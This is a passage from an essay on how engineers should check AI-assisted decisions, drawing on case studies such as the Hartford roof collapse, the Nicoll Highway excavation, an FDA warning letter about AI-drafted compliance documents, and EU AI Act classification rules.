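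In the three months before doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. The patients may have differed, and the centres were busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with AI. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to highlight something, a habit that might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

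The result applies best to similar work, such as searching drone video for cracks in a bridge. It applies less to checking a beam calculation, which doesn't depend on noticing something in a moving picture. The evidence is thin even in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that studies rarely discussed loss of skill and hadn't systematically tracked it over time.

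Stein proposes that staff do selected reviews without AI on a regular schedule. One working day a month would take about 5% of a reviewer's time. The firm would also have to keep the older tools, data and written procedures, because an inspector can't practise a manual survey without maintained forms. Stein doesn't say how much practice is enough, but the planted-error tests would be a reasonable way to find out.

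### Whether weak review is better than none

Someone who defends ordinary review can accept all this evidence and still want a person to check the output. Suppose 20 of the agency's 400 recommendations are wrong, and its reviewer does as well as the experts in *EduPanel*, a generous assumption for someone with under six minutes per recommendation. The reviewer would mistakenly object to 38 good recommendations but would stop about nine of the wrong ones, whereas all 20 would go ahead without a reviewer.

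If each mistaken objection takes an hour to resolve, the review takes about 75 hours a week, including the reviewer's own time. It is worth having if each error it stops would otherwise have caused more than about nine hours of work. Digging up the wrong stretch of road wastes far more time than that, so even this poor review would save far more work than it requires.

Green would answer that the agency has made the wrong comparison. If the agency would never have used the tool without a reviewer, the alternative is the old practice of engineers choosing the repairs themselves. The 11 errors that still go ahead each week are then a reason not to use the tool even with a reviewer, unless the engineers made at least as many on their own.

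Stein reports that in an experiment with 457 clinicians, an accurate model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, while a biased one lowered it by 11.3. Using the smaller gain, the advice would do more good than harm as long as it was bad in fewer than about one case in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is wrong for road repairs, but it shows why a modest rate of automation bias isn't enough reason to reject a tool.

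The agency could settle the question with a trial on past repairs, where it already knows what each site needed. One group of engineers would decide without the tool, another would review its recommendations, and the agency would compare both with the tool alone. The reviewers would have to work at their normal pace, because if they get 25 minutes a case in the trial and under six afterwards, the trial will overstate how many errors they catch in practice.

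## Does the model describe this site?

People who hold the four views disagree first about how much anyone can learn about a site without visiting it. Those who want software to test the constraints first would focus on improving records, because a program can compare a design with a survey in seconds. People who want the signing professional to be able to reproduce the result are more likely to want that person to have visited the site.

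*What's the role of engineering judgement in the age of AI?* (Rustell, 2026) argues for looking at the ground, using the example of a geotechnical engineer who reviews an AI-generated retaining wall design. The design passes every code check, but the ground in the site photographs concerns her. She remembers a similar site where an undocumented trench had changed the drainage, so she orders more boreholes, which reveal trapped groundwater that the original investigation missed.

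Rustell, who runs an AI company, offers this as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that experienced engineers' hunches are usually right. Even in the story, the engineer judged from experience only that drilling was worth the money, and the boreholes then revealed the water. An authority with 600 junctions faces a similar choice. It can't study them all closely, so it has to decide which facts are doubtful enough to justify a visit.

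### Checking the junction's assumptions

A reviewer can make that choice in six steps:

1. List the assumptions that drive the result.
2. Trace each one to a source with a date.
3. Compare the site with the model's range of validity.
4. Visit the site or take measurements where an assumption is doubtful.
5. Vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the decision changes.
6. Set trigger levels for what someone will measure once work starts.

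The model predicts 4.2 injury crashes a year at the junction, or 2.9 with a turning lane. For example, a supermarket might have opened an entrance on the side road in 2025.

| Assumption | Source | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 vehicles a day use the main road | Traffic count, May 2023 | Probably still about right |
| 3,000 vehicles a day use the side road | Traffic count, May 2023 | Older than the supermarket entrance |
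| No entrance lies within 50 metres of the junction | Aerial photograph, 2022 | The new entrance is 40 metres away |
| A turning lane multiplies crashes by 0.69 | Studies of junctions with no entrance nearby | May not apply here |

The dates reveal the problem before anyone leaves the office. A new count finds 5,400 vehicles a day on the side road. If the model has crashes rise with side-road traffic to the power of 0.4, the prediction becomes

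4.2 × (5,400 / 3,000)^0.4 ≈ 5.3 injury crashes a year

The lane would cut this to about 3.7, preventing 1.6 crashes a year instead of 1.3. The new count seems to strengthen the case for the lane.

The model's developers fitted it to junctions without a supermarket entrance so close, and a new traffic count wouldn't make the model valid for this junction. Engineering New Zealand says that road designs and forecasts must take account of human behaviour, which is easier to see on site. A reviewer who stands there on a Saturday morning might notice that the new lane would run past the entrance, so some drivers leaving the supermarket would have to cut across the lane.

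Suppose the lane is worth its cost only if it prevents at least 1.2 injury crashes a year. It does with the factor of 0.69. If the entrance raises the factor to 0.80, the lane prevents only 1.1 and the authority shouldn't build it. A 10% error in the new side-road count would change the crash prediction by only about 4%, so counting the traffic again would waste money. The authority would learn more from the crash records of junctions that already have both a turning lane and an entrance.

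If the authority builds the lane, injury crashes would be a poor trigger for reviewing it. Suppose the authority promises a review if there are seven or more injury crashes in the first year. Even if the lane has no effect and crashes continue at 5.3 a year, the chance of reaching seven is only about 28%. Near misses and blocked entrances happen far more often, so a week of video could show a problem before enough people had been hurt for the crash count to confirm it.

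### A wall that became a beam

The description of the junction was correct until the supermarket made it out of date. The designers' description of the large house with the weak concrete slab was wrong from the start.

The walls on the two storeys didn't line up, so a first-floor slab had to carry a blockwork wall. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) explains that the designers modelled the masonry as slim concrete walls to save time. They then exported the slab from a three-dimensional program to a two-dimensional one to work out its reinforcement. According to Building Engineer, the export turned the wall into a line of equivalent stiffness, which acted as a beam as deep as the wall was high.

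A beam's bending stiffness rises with the cube of its depth. A wall 2.5 metres high is ten times as deep as a slab 250 millimetres thick, so for the same width it is 1,000 times as stiff. Load goes mostly to the stiffest part of a structure, so the wall, modelled as a beam, took load that real blockwork can't carry, and the slab seemed to need little steel.

The finished slab had around 50% of the reinforcement it needed according to Building Engineer, and less than half according to Livesey. The error was discovered after the wall above cracked badly, when a contractor was about to add 75 millimetres of screed. Workers propped the slab, then took down ceilings and moved services to fit a heavy steel beam under the wall.

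A quick look at the model's stresses in the wall would have shown that blockwork couldn't resist them, but the designers were interested in the slab. Livesey lists other missing checks, including hand calculations, an independent review and a check of the final drawings by an experienced engineer. A one-line entry in a list of assumptions, "wall: continuous concrete", might have exposed the mismatch if someone had compared it with the architect's drawing.

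CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes an engineer who found the same kind of error while checking a model of a whole building. The engineer considered making the wall material softer in the software but expected little effect, because the wall is so stiff. By the figures above, a wall with a tenth of the stiffness would still be 100 times as stiff as the slab. CROSS advises designers to treat masonry only as a load, except in unusual cases. The slab may then need more reinforcement, but its safety no longer depends on the wall acting as a beam.

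Tools also cause trouble when engineers use them outside their range of validity. CROSS reports that some engineers use spreadsheets meant for evenly loaded slabs to check transfer slabs, which carry columns that don't line up with those below. The check is for punching shear, in which a column breaks through the slab around it. Design standards are of limited help because they don't explicitly cover transfer slabs (IStructE, 2025). The reviewer has to find out which kinds of slab the spreadsheet was designed for.

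Supports are another common source of error. In *Safety Report Examples*, Livesey describes a brick retaining wall 1.8 metres high that the designer modelled as panels 4.5 metres long, each held rigidly along three sides. The design submitted for approval had movement joints every 4.5 metres, gaps that let each panel move, so the panels had no rigid support at their ends. The designer also assumed that compacted fill under the foundation could bear 800 kilonewtons per square metre. Comparing the drawing with the model could have revealed the mistake about the joints, but checking the assumption about the fill required a test on site.

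### A structural analysis from one photograph

Software can now guess the supports, the loads and everything else in a structural model. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) presents a group of language-model agents that turned one photograph into a structural report in 22 minutes for about $1. Wilke estimates that the same work would take a person two to four days. The photograph showed someone holding a steel shelf bracket against a wall, which is much simpler than a building site.

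One agent used the hand in the picture to estimate the bracket's size, and inferred from the zinc coating and the type of product that it was made of mild steel. Another assumed a household shelf carrying 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms. The picture couldn't show how firmly screws would hold the bracket, so the agent proposed three versions of the supports. The stiffest fixed the whole back of the upright, another fixed the three screw holes, and the loosest fully fixed only the top hole and let the bracket slide vertically at the other two.

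A conventional finite element program calculated the stresses and movements, and other agents compared them with hand formulas and a design code. The system concluded that the bracket would fail. With the three holes fixed, its tip would sag 10.8 millimetres when the limit was 2.5, and the maximum safe load was 4.7 kilograms.

Wilke then measured the bracket. Five of the ten dimensions fell outside the margin of 15% either way that the system had given them.

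| Dimension | From the photograph (mm) | Measured (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm length | 125 | 150 |
| Thickness | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Hole diameter | 5 | 6 |
| Position of first hole | 25 | 12.5 |
| Position of third hole | 100 | 119.5 |

The system had estimated the dimensions by three methods that agreed to within 25%. But all three relied on the same photograph, so their agreement was weak evidence.

By luck, the errors in length and thickness do not change the verdict. The sag depends on the cube of the length divided by the cube of the thickness, and both true values are 1.2 times the estimates, so the errors cancel. The bending stress falls from 480 megapascals to 400, which is still three times the limit of 133. If the true thickness had been smaller than the estimate by the same factor, the sag would have been about three times the predicted figure.

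The load matters more, because nobody told the system what the shelf was for. It calculated that the bracket can hold four kilograms of towels but not 20 kilograms of books, so asking the owner would settle more than taking a better photograph. Wilke also acknowledges that the analysis left out screws pulling out of plasterboard, so a bracket could pass all the checks and still come off the wall.

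The system proposed a bracket twice as thick. This reduced the stress to 157 megapascals, still above the limit of 133, yet the system rated the new design a "conditional pass". An engineer should reject the design or find a good reason to accept a smaller safety margin.

Wilke leaves the engineer to confirm the dimensions and material, judge whether the mesh is fine enough, verify the supports and loads, decide whether the results are plausible, and sign. The checking agents are also language models, which Wilke lists as a limitation. The system is still useful for planning a visit. It ranked thickness and how the load is spread as the largest uncertainties, so the engineer knows to bring callipers and ask about the shelf.

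### Hartford's sagging roof

At the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut, engineers trusted a computer analysis over measurements of the real structure. The arena's roof was a space frame, a deep grid of steel bars measuring 91 by 110 metres and resting on four legs. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) describes how workers assembled the frame on the ground and then jacked it up. Inspectors reported excessive sagging at some joints while it was still on the ground, but nobody acted. Once in position, the frame sagged twice as much as the analysis had predicted. The design engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

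Some difference between predicted and measured sag is normal, but this one needed explaining. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18, which is 28% more. If the prediction was for the bare frame, the extra weight should have increased the sag by about 28%, but it was double the prediction. In that case, the real frame was only about 64% as stiff as the one in the model (1.28 / 2 = 0.64). The jacks had just lifted the whole frame, so their pressure readings could have given its weight.

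The warnings continued. A subcontractor couldn't fit the outer panels to the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay, so he cut and remade the supports. After the arena opened, a member of the public told the city that the roof looked unsafe, and the designers again said it was safe. ASCE (2020) describes this assurance as the end of the last clear chance to prevent the collapse.

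On 18 January 1978, the roof collapsed under snow at 4:19 a.m., a few hours after 5,000 basketball fans had left. Nobody was hurt. Martin and Delatte estimated the load that night at 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the 140 the roof should have been able to carry.

Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated for the city's panel, found that the computer model contained only the main bars and applied the roof load only where they met. It left out the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer halfway along. This matters because a slender bar under compression can bow sideways, or buckle, at a load of

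P = π²EI / L²

where *E* is the stiffness of the steel, *I* depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and *L* is the length between braces. The design called for bracing the outer top bars every 15 feet, but the finished roof braced them only every 30. Doubling *L* cuts the buckling load to a quarter.

The investigators calculated that the top bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%. No bar can carry that much, so these bars had presumably bowed early and passed their load to others. Photographs taken during construction showed two bowed bars.

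Other investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. Loomis and Loomis thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed sideways, though they also blamed gross design errors. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard. The design engineers disputed the Zetlin findings, and the parties settled out of court. None of these explanations shows that the doubled sag was a harmless difference between theory and practice.

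A written trigger level would have helped at Hartford. If the engineers had agreed beforehand to recheck the model whenever the sag exceeded the prediction by 25%, they would have had to explain the measurement before anyone installed the roof deck.

### Nicoll Highway and the raised limits

Trigger levels also fail if people can raise them whenever a reading gets too high. On 20 April 2004, a deep excavation for a railway tunnel collapsed beside Nicoll Highway in Singapore, killing four workers. Six lanes of the road sank, in places by 13 metres.

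The crew was digging between concrete walls cast in the ground. Steel struts ran across the excavation and pressed against horizontal beams, called walers, along the walls. The soil was marine clay, which drains too slowly for water to escape during digging. As soft clay deforms, the trapped water carries more of the pressure and the clay gets weaker.

The designers used Plaxis, a finite element program for soil, with an option called Method A. It calculates the clay's strength from its effective-stress properties, which describe how the soil grains press on one another. Method A didn't account for the clay's weakening when used with the simple soil model the designers chose. Tunnels & Tunnelling reports that it overestimated the clay's undrained strength, its strength when water can't escape, by about 50%.

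An error of that size can remove most of the load from a design. In a simplified calculation, the net pressure pushing a wall inwards just below the bottom of the dig is

γH − 4c

where *γ* is the weight of the soil per cubic metre, *H* the depth of the dig and *c* the undrained strength. The strength counts four times because it reduces the push on one side of the wall and adds to the resistance on the other. Take an imaginary dig 15 metres deep in soil weighing 16 kilonewtons per cubic metre. If the true strength is 40 kilonewtons per square metre, the net pressure is 240 − 160 = 80. With a strength of 60, it is 240 − 240 = 0, so the soil seems to need no help from the wall.

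Repeating the analysis with the same method would have given the same wrong answer, just as repeating the code's strength check would have passed the wall of Sleipner A. The engineers needed to compare the clay strength in the model with measurements at each depth. Tunnels & Tunnelling mentions tests in the area with a piezocone, an instrumented probe pushed into the ground by a machine. They indicated that the clay got hardly any stronger below the stiffer layer between the upper and lower marine clays. But Method A ties strength to the pressure of the soil above, so it tends to predict a steady increase with depth.

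A comparison with other projects would also have raised questions about the wall's thickness. STRUCTURE magazine (2021) notes that an excavation this deep in such poor ground would typically need a wall about 1,500 millimetres thick, twice the thickness used.

The instruments recorded the walls moving more than the design predicted. The contractor's team adjusted its analysis to match the readings (called back analysis) and adopted higher limits, and work continued. Tunnels & Tunnelling's *inquiry blasts lax site and design* reports that the official inquiry found people on the project had not taken warnings of the collapse seriously, and concluded that the collapse "could have been prevented". The walls and walers were too weak for the real loads. When the connections between struts and walers failed, the rest of the system couldn't carry their load.

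Back analysis is a legitimate way to learn from readings, but one set of wall movements can fit several explanations. The clay may be less stiff than expected, which might only mean more movement, or it may be weaker, which means more load on the struts. The team should therefore check whether the revised model also predicts the strut forces. It then has to check every strut and connection under the revised model's loads before raising the alarm limit.

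Singapore changed its rules after the Nicoll Highway collapse. Create's *The construction failures that caused the Nicoll Highway collapse* reports that the Land Transport Authority now requires both drained and undrained analyses, proper back analysis and maximum allowable movements. Designers must also fully consider what happens if one level of struts fails. The building regulator called for a check on all uses of Plaxis.

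### Designing for ground that nobody knows well

Better data would have helped at Nicoll Highway, but boreholes can't reveal all the soil between them. The best way to handle this uncertainty is the observational method, which the American soil engineer Ralph Peck set out in 1969. The team designs for the conditions it thinks most likely, works out what it would measure in those conditions and in the worst credible ones, and decides in advance what to do if the readings are bad. It then takes measurements and adapts the design as work goes on.

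In the imaginary dig, the team might think the clay's strength is most likely 50 kilonewtons per square metre but could be as low as 40. The net pressure is then 40 in the likely case and 80 in the worst. Suppose the model predicts that, early in the dig, the wall will move 10 millimetres in the likely case and 20 in the worst. If the team measures 19 millimetres, it adds a row of struts before digging deeper. If it measures 11, the contractor can leave out those struts and save their cost. A conventional design for the worst case would have included them from the start.

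This method partly reconciles people who trust data with people who want someone on site, because the team needs a model to interpret a reading of 19 and needs that reading to tell which version of the model describes the site. It also fits the view that the capacity for human review should be measured, since someone must have time to read the instruments and the authority to stop the dig.

A trigger level has to leave enough time to respond:

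review level = stop level − (rate of movement × time needed to respond)

If the crew must stop work once the wall has moved 40 millimetres, the review level should be no higher than 25 millimetres, assuming the wall could move 3 millimetres a day and extra struts take five days to arrive and install. Keeping the struts on site might cut the response time to two days and allow a review level of 34 millimetres. The assumed rate of movement should be the fastest the team thinks credible, since movement often speeds up before a failure.

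The method works only if the team can still change the design, which is easy with struts that a crew hasn't installed and very hard with a finished roof. It is also unsafe where a part can fail suddenly. A wall may move very little before a steel connection supporting it fails, so the team has to either measure the force in the struts as well or make the connections strong enough for the worst case from the start.

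Commercial pressure is harder to design for. A contractor who has saved money by leaving out struts has a reason to explain away a reading that would mean putting them back. Someone who doesn't pay for the delay should therefore be responsible for the limits, and only that person should be able to raise them.

Monitoring may also protect workers without preventing damage to the project. Pennington describes a New Zealand road project where limited access and time had restricted the information about the ground. Workers had cut into the foot of a slope and were installing soil nails, long steel bars that hold the ground together. They saw early signs of movement and moved away before the slope collapsed, but the weight of the fallen soil may have affected the stability of the road it landed on.

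## Can the action lawfully and practically be carried out?

After its new traffic count, the road authority still thinks the turning lane could be worth building. A designer then checks the planned lane against utility records and property boundaries. A gas main runs under the verge where the lane would go, and the outer 1.5 metres of the scheme would take part of someone's front garden. Either problem could stop the work, even though the crash prediction hasn't changed.

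The practical limits come first because they are easy to check, and if the lane doesn't fit, there is no need to apply for permits. Space is the easiest limit to check. The lane is 3.3 metres wide and the footway beside it is 2 metres, so together they need 5.3 metres, but the authority owns only 3.8 metres beyond the present kerb.

The gas main is harder to assess without a site visit. The records put it 0.75 metres down, and the crew has to dig 0.65 metres for the new road's foundation, which would leave 10 centimetres of soil over the pipe. If the pipe is 20 centimetres shallower than recorded, it is in the excavator's path. Someone has to find it with a detector and then dig a few small holes by hand to confirm its depth.

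The designer also has to consider access, equipment and skills. An excavator and the lorries removing the soil would close one traffic lane on a road with 14,000 vehicles a day, so the crew may have to work at night. The contractor needs people qualified to dig beside a live gas main. If the main stays where it is, every later repair to it will close the turning lane.

Whether a plan is feasible also depends on the order in which the work must be done. Suppose the only new route for the gas main lies under the strip of garden. The authority then has to buy the land, which takes nine months, before the gas company can move the pipe, which takes six. The crew then needs ten weeks to build the lane, bringing the total to over 17 months. If the grant expires after 12 months, the authority can't build the lane on this plan, however many crashes the lane would prevent.

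The pipe also changes the budget. The authority had decided that the lane must prevent at least 1.2 injury crashes a year to be worth its cost. Suppose it assumed a price of £600,000, and moving the main adds £250,000. The lane then has to prevent

1.2 × 850,000 / 600,000 = 1.7 injury crashes a year

The model predicts that the lane would prevent about 1.6, or 1.1 if the supermarket entrance makes it less effective, so it is no longer worth building on either estimate. A concrete slab over the main might cost only £80,000, which would lower the threshold to about 1.4 and make the lane worth building on the higher estimate. Only the gas company can decide whether a slab is acceptable, so the authority should ask before anyone draws the lane in detail.

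The planning tool that recommended the lane probably used one typical price for all 600 junctions. That is reasonable for a ranking, but this junction isn't typical.

### A heat pump that didn't fit the usual pattern

In *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making*, Gass follows the electrical design for an American house with two heat pumps. Each outdoor unit has its own circuit and passes power on to an indoor unit. According to the label on the larger outdoor unit, the wires must be able to carry at least 22 amps, and the breaker, which cuts the current if there is a fault, must be rated at no more than 30 amps.

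When the designer asked an AI tool for wire and breaker sizes, it suggested 12-gauge copper wire and breakers rated close to the 22 amps, which is common practice in American houses. But Gass puts the limit for that wire at 20 amps in this application, so it was too thin. Some of the tool's answers used a breaker that disconnects only one of the two live wires, although a 240-volt unit of this kind needs both disconnected together. The tool also left out wire rated for wet places, which the units need because they stand outdoors. The smaller heat pump had lower limits, so the designer couldn't copy the larger one's circuit.

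The tool's arithmetic was fine. It had assumed the usual conditions because nobody had told it about the actual ones.

Gass's corrections need some checking too. Gass says the tool should have added 25% for continuous load, but manufacturers normally include that margin in the minimum printed on the label. The 20-amp limit also has exceptions. The National Electrical Code, the model for most American wiring rules, allows 25 amps on 12-gauge copper where the insulation and terminals are rated for 75°C, and it has special breaker rules for air-conditioning circuits. Whether the same thin wire is lawful can therefore vary from house to house, and the electrician has to look at the cable to find out.

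Gass wanted to study how a designer reasons with AI, not to measure accuracy, so this one house doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does suggest giving the tool the label, voltage, cable type and location at the start as a simple precaution. But a person has to know that those four details matter, and anyone who knows that could probably have caught the errors.

### Finding the legal limits

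An engineer can look for the legal limits on a job in six steps:

1. Find out which authorities have power over the site.
2. Identify the edition of each code that is in force there, and the date that decides which edition applies.
3. Look for local amendments.
4. List the permits, land rights, environmental and heritage protections, duties to give notice before digging, and rules on working hours and workplace safety.
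5. Sort the limits into what the law forbids, what needs someone's consent and what needs a recorded justification.
6. Mark the limits that need a specialist or an authority's ruling, and name the person who will get it.

Engineers often go wrong at the second and third steps. American states adopt new editions of the National Electrical Code at different times, and many amend it, so the newest edition may not be the law at a given house. Some places use the edition in force when the owner applied for the permit, while others have a transition period.

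For the junction, suppose the local rules produce this list:

| Limit | Kind | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Digging by machine before anyone has located the gas main | Forbidden | Nobody can waive it |
| Building on the strip of garden | Needs consent | The owner, unless the authority has the power to force a sale |
| Moving or covering the gas main | Needs consent | The gas company |
| Working at night | Needs consent | The town's noise officer |
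| Making the footway or lane narrower than the standard | Needs a recorded justification | The authority's chief engineer |

If the law forbids an action, the crew has to work another way. If the action needs consent, getting it takes time and it may never be granted. If the action departs from a standard, the authority can approve it itself, provided that an engineer can defend the reasons in writing.

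Even if the chief engineer accepted a 3-metre lane and a 1.5-metre footway, the authority would still have to buy some of the land. Together they need 4.5 metres and only 3.8 are available, so the lane would take 0.7 metres of the garden. The owner might sell a narrow strip more readily than a wide one, but the authority can't substitute a written justification for the owner's agreement.

Software can check the widths but not whether the owner will sell. Until the signed agreement arrives, that line should read "cannot be determined", because a planning tool that assumes consent will produce a start date that nobody can keep. An informal "that should be fine" from the gas company isn't consent either. The file should record the permission's reference number, date, any conditions and expiry date.

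Some entries need expertise an engineer doesn't have. If old deeds leave it unclear who owns the verge, a land lawyer needs to look into it. If the garden wall is 200 years old, a heritage officer has to say whether the law protects it. Both answers take weeks, but an authority that guesses wrong may have to rebuild the wall.

### The duty that the AI agent never mentioned

This method depends on a complete list, and an AI tool may leave something out. That happened at a factory in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected it in October 2025 and sent a warning letter the following April. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told inspectors that it used AI agents to help comply with regulations. The agents had drafted product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, the standing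 instructions for making and checking each batch.

The inspectors found that the firm had distributed its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that the manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. Federal rules require this validation before distribution. The firm replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it.

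The FDA separately found the firm in violation for not reviewing the AI's documents for accuracy and compliance. If the firm resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this work.

That kind of review would catch a wrong temperature in a procedure. It would catch the missing validation only if the reviewer already knew about the duty or compared the documents with the regulation. Proofreading can't reveal a requirement that the documents omit, so the reviewer needs a list of requirements from another source.

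The AI can't fairly be blamed for everything at Purolea. The inspectors saw insects and filth in the building. The firm released drugs without testing them for microbes and trusted its suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. A firm run like this might have missed the validation requirement with a human consultant too. The letter also doesn't record what the firm asked the agent, which may have answered a narrow question correctly.

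The junction's designer could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot which permits a turning lane needs and relying on its list. It would be safer to start from the authority's permit checklist and its file on the last turning lane it built, then ask the chatbot what might be missing. Ruling out an unnecessary permit takes a phone call, which can be much less trouble than missing a required one.

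### How reliably models state the law

The best-known error rates come from models that are long out of date. Samsami cites a 2024 study in which general-purpose models invented answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases. In a 2025 study, commercial legal research tools, which look up sources before answering, still invented answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Remembering a court case is also a different task from applying a building code.

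The 2026 multiple-choice test on Hong Kong's fire code by Qiu and colleagues is closer to an engineer's work. Most commercial models scored 80% to 90%, but one model did worse when the prompt didn't name Hong Kong, so the designer should always state the jurisdiction, and preferably the code's edition.

Even 90% is low for a job with many limits. If the lane depends on 12 legal requirements and a model states each correctly nine times in ten, the chance that it gets all 12 right is

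0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28%

At 98% accuracy, the chance would be 78%. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster in obscure local rules, so a model may do well on most sites and badly on a few.

A multiple-choice question also identifies the relevant rule for the model and includes the right answer among the options. Purolea's problem was that nobody asked about the rule. To measure omissions, a firm could take ten finished projects, ask the model to list the permits each one needed, and compare the lists with the permits in the files. If the projects needed 80 permits and the model listed 74 of them, the firm would then have to check how serious the six omissions were, because forgetting a permit to park a skip on the road is an annoyance, but forgetting to notify the gas company could kill someone.

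The designer should ask for the clause and edition behind each rule a model states, then open that clause in the official text. This catches an invented clause at once. A real clause from a replaced edition is harder to spot because it reads like current law. For example, the European Union's AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date when most duties for high-risk AI would begin to apply, but a regulation signed on 8 July 2026 postponed them. A model trained before that July would give the old date unless it looked up the change.

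### Whether the law lets the tool do the job

A turning lane can be lawful even if the law restricts the software used to propose it. The authority therefore has to check the law on the software separately from the law on the roadwork.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into this class. The first covers AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU safety laws require an outside body to assess. The safety controls of a cable car might qualify. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

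The Annex III entry that matters most to engineers is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Samsami points out that this list is closed and does not include buildings, bridges or tunnels. The entry covers running the infrastructure but not designing or inspecting it. Software that sizes a building's beams or grades a bridge's condition is therefore outside the high-risk class, although many engineers would call it the most safety-critical software they have.

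The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because it helps to prevent a collapse while the road is in use. The draft's general list of safety functions also includes detecting worn parts that need maintenance, but its road examples exclude software that predicts maintenance needs when this is only one of several precautions. The Commission tells readers to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. If a road authority stopped sending inspectors because its crack-detection software worked so well, the software might then become high-risk.

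A tool for road traffic is high-risk only if the organisation using it is one that a national government has designated as critical under a separate EU law on resilience. With that condition, the position of some common functions is as follows:

| What the software does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic | High-risk, if the operator is designated |
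| Analyses traffic flow without changing anything | Not high-risk |
| Detects heavy objects on a weak bridge | High-risk, if the operator is designated |
| Grades a bridge's condition for an inspection | Not high-risk, according to Samsami |
| Allocates crews using profiles of individual workers | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Infers workers' emotions | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

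A contractor can buy several of these functions in one package. Samsami analyses a platform with five AI agents for repairing a highway bridge and finds five different legal positions. The contractor should therefore classify each function separately and record a date and an owner for each classification.

Samsami considers it unsettled whether software may watch an excavator driver for signs of fatigue, since the Act bans inferring emotions at work. The Commission's draft suggests this is allowed, because an example about car drivers treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

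All of this could still change. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding, although regulators will probably use them as a benchmark. The Commission published the draft in May, before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. The text excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

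If the junction were in an EU country, the authority's crash model would probably not be high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it only informs a decision about next year's road works. But the model's whole purpose is to reduce injuries, which fits the new definition fairly well. The authority should record why it thinks the model falls outside the high-risk class and review that reasoning when the Commission issues final guidelines. If the authority let the same software change the signal timings, the draft's traffic-light example would apply, and the system would be high-risk if the authority were designated.

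### What the EU requires of high-risk tools, and when

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign competent, trained people to oversee it, and to give them authority and support. The organisation must also take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the supplier's instructions.

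The supplier must also prepare for this oversight. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight the system needs and cover the technical measures that help users interpret its output. A road authority buying signal-control software could ask for the part of this assessment on how long a proper check takes, to work out how many staff it needs.

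The European Union moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, if a high-risk system is meant for use by public authorities, the supplier and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

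The July regulation took machinery, including construction plant, out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements for AI to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, so a contractor with a self-driving excavator will find most of the relevant duties in that law.

Whatever the level of risk, any organisation that uses AI in its work must take measures to support its staff's understanding of it, though the amended Act doesn't require the organisation to guarantee any individual's level of understanding. This duty applies even to an engineering office that uses a chatbot only to summarise ground reports. Outside the high-risk class, the Act leaves the checking of a beam design to building codes, contracts and professional rules.

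### The team leader at the bridge

American law indirectly limits what the software can replace in a bridge inspection. According to Samsami, the National Bridge Inspection Standards require the owner to provide at least one team leader at the bridge, who must meet minimum qualifications and actively take part in the inspection at all times. Samsami searched the full text of the regulation and found no mention of artificial intelligence, drones, or unmanned or automated inspection.

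An owner may therefore use a drone to photograph the bridge and software to mark the cracks in the photographs. But if the qualified inspector stays in the office and grades the bridge from those photographs, the inspection breaks the rule, even if the software found more cracks than a person on a rope would have. The team leader must also be able to take responsibility for the result where licensing law applies.

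The rule limits how much time the software can save. Suppose an inspection takes six hours at the bridge and four hours to write up. Software that halves the writing time saves two hours out of ten. An owner with 200 bridges would save 400 hours, a worthwhile amount, but a business case can't count the 1,200 hours at the bridges as savings unless federal law changes.

The rule may be too strict, because inspectors' hours on site might do more good at the few bridges where the software has found something odd. Finding out would take a trial in which inspectors and software examine the same bridges independently and somebody counts what each one missed. Until then, the rule guarantees that a qualified person is present to notice what the camera wasn't pointing at, such as a bearing that has seized behind a beam.

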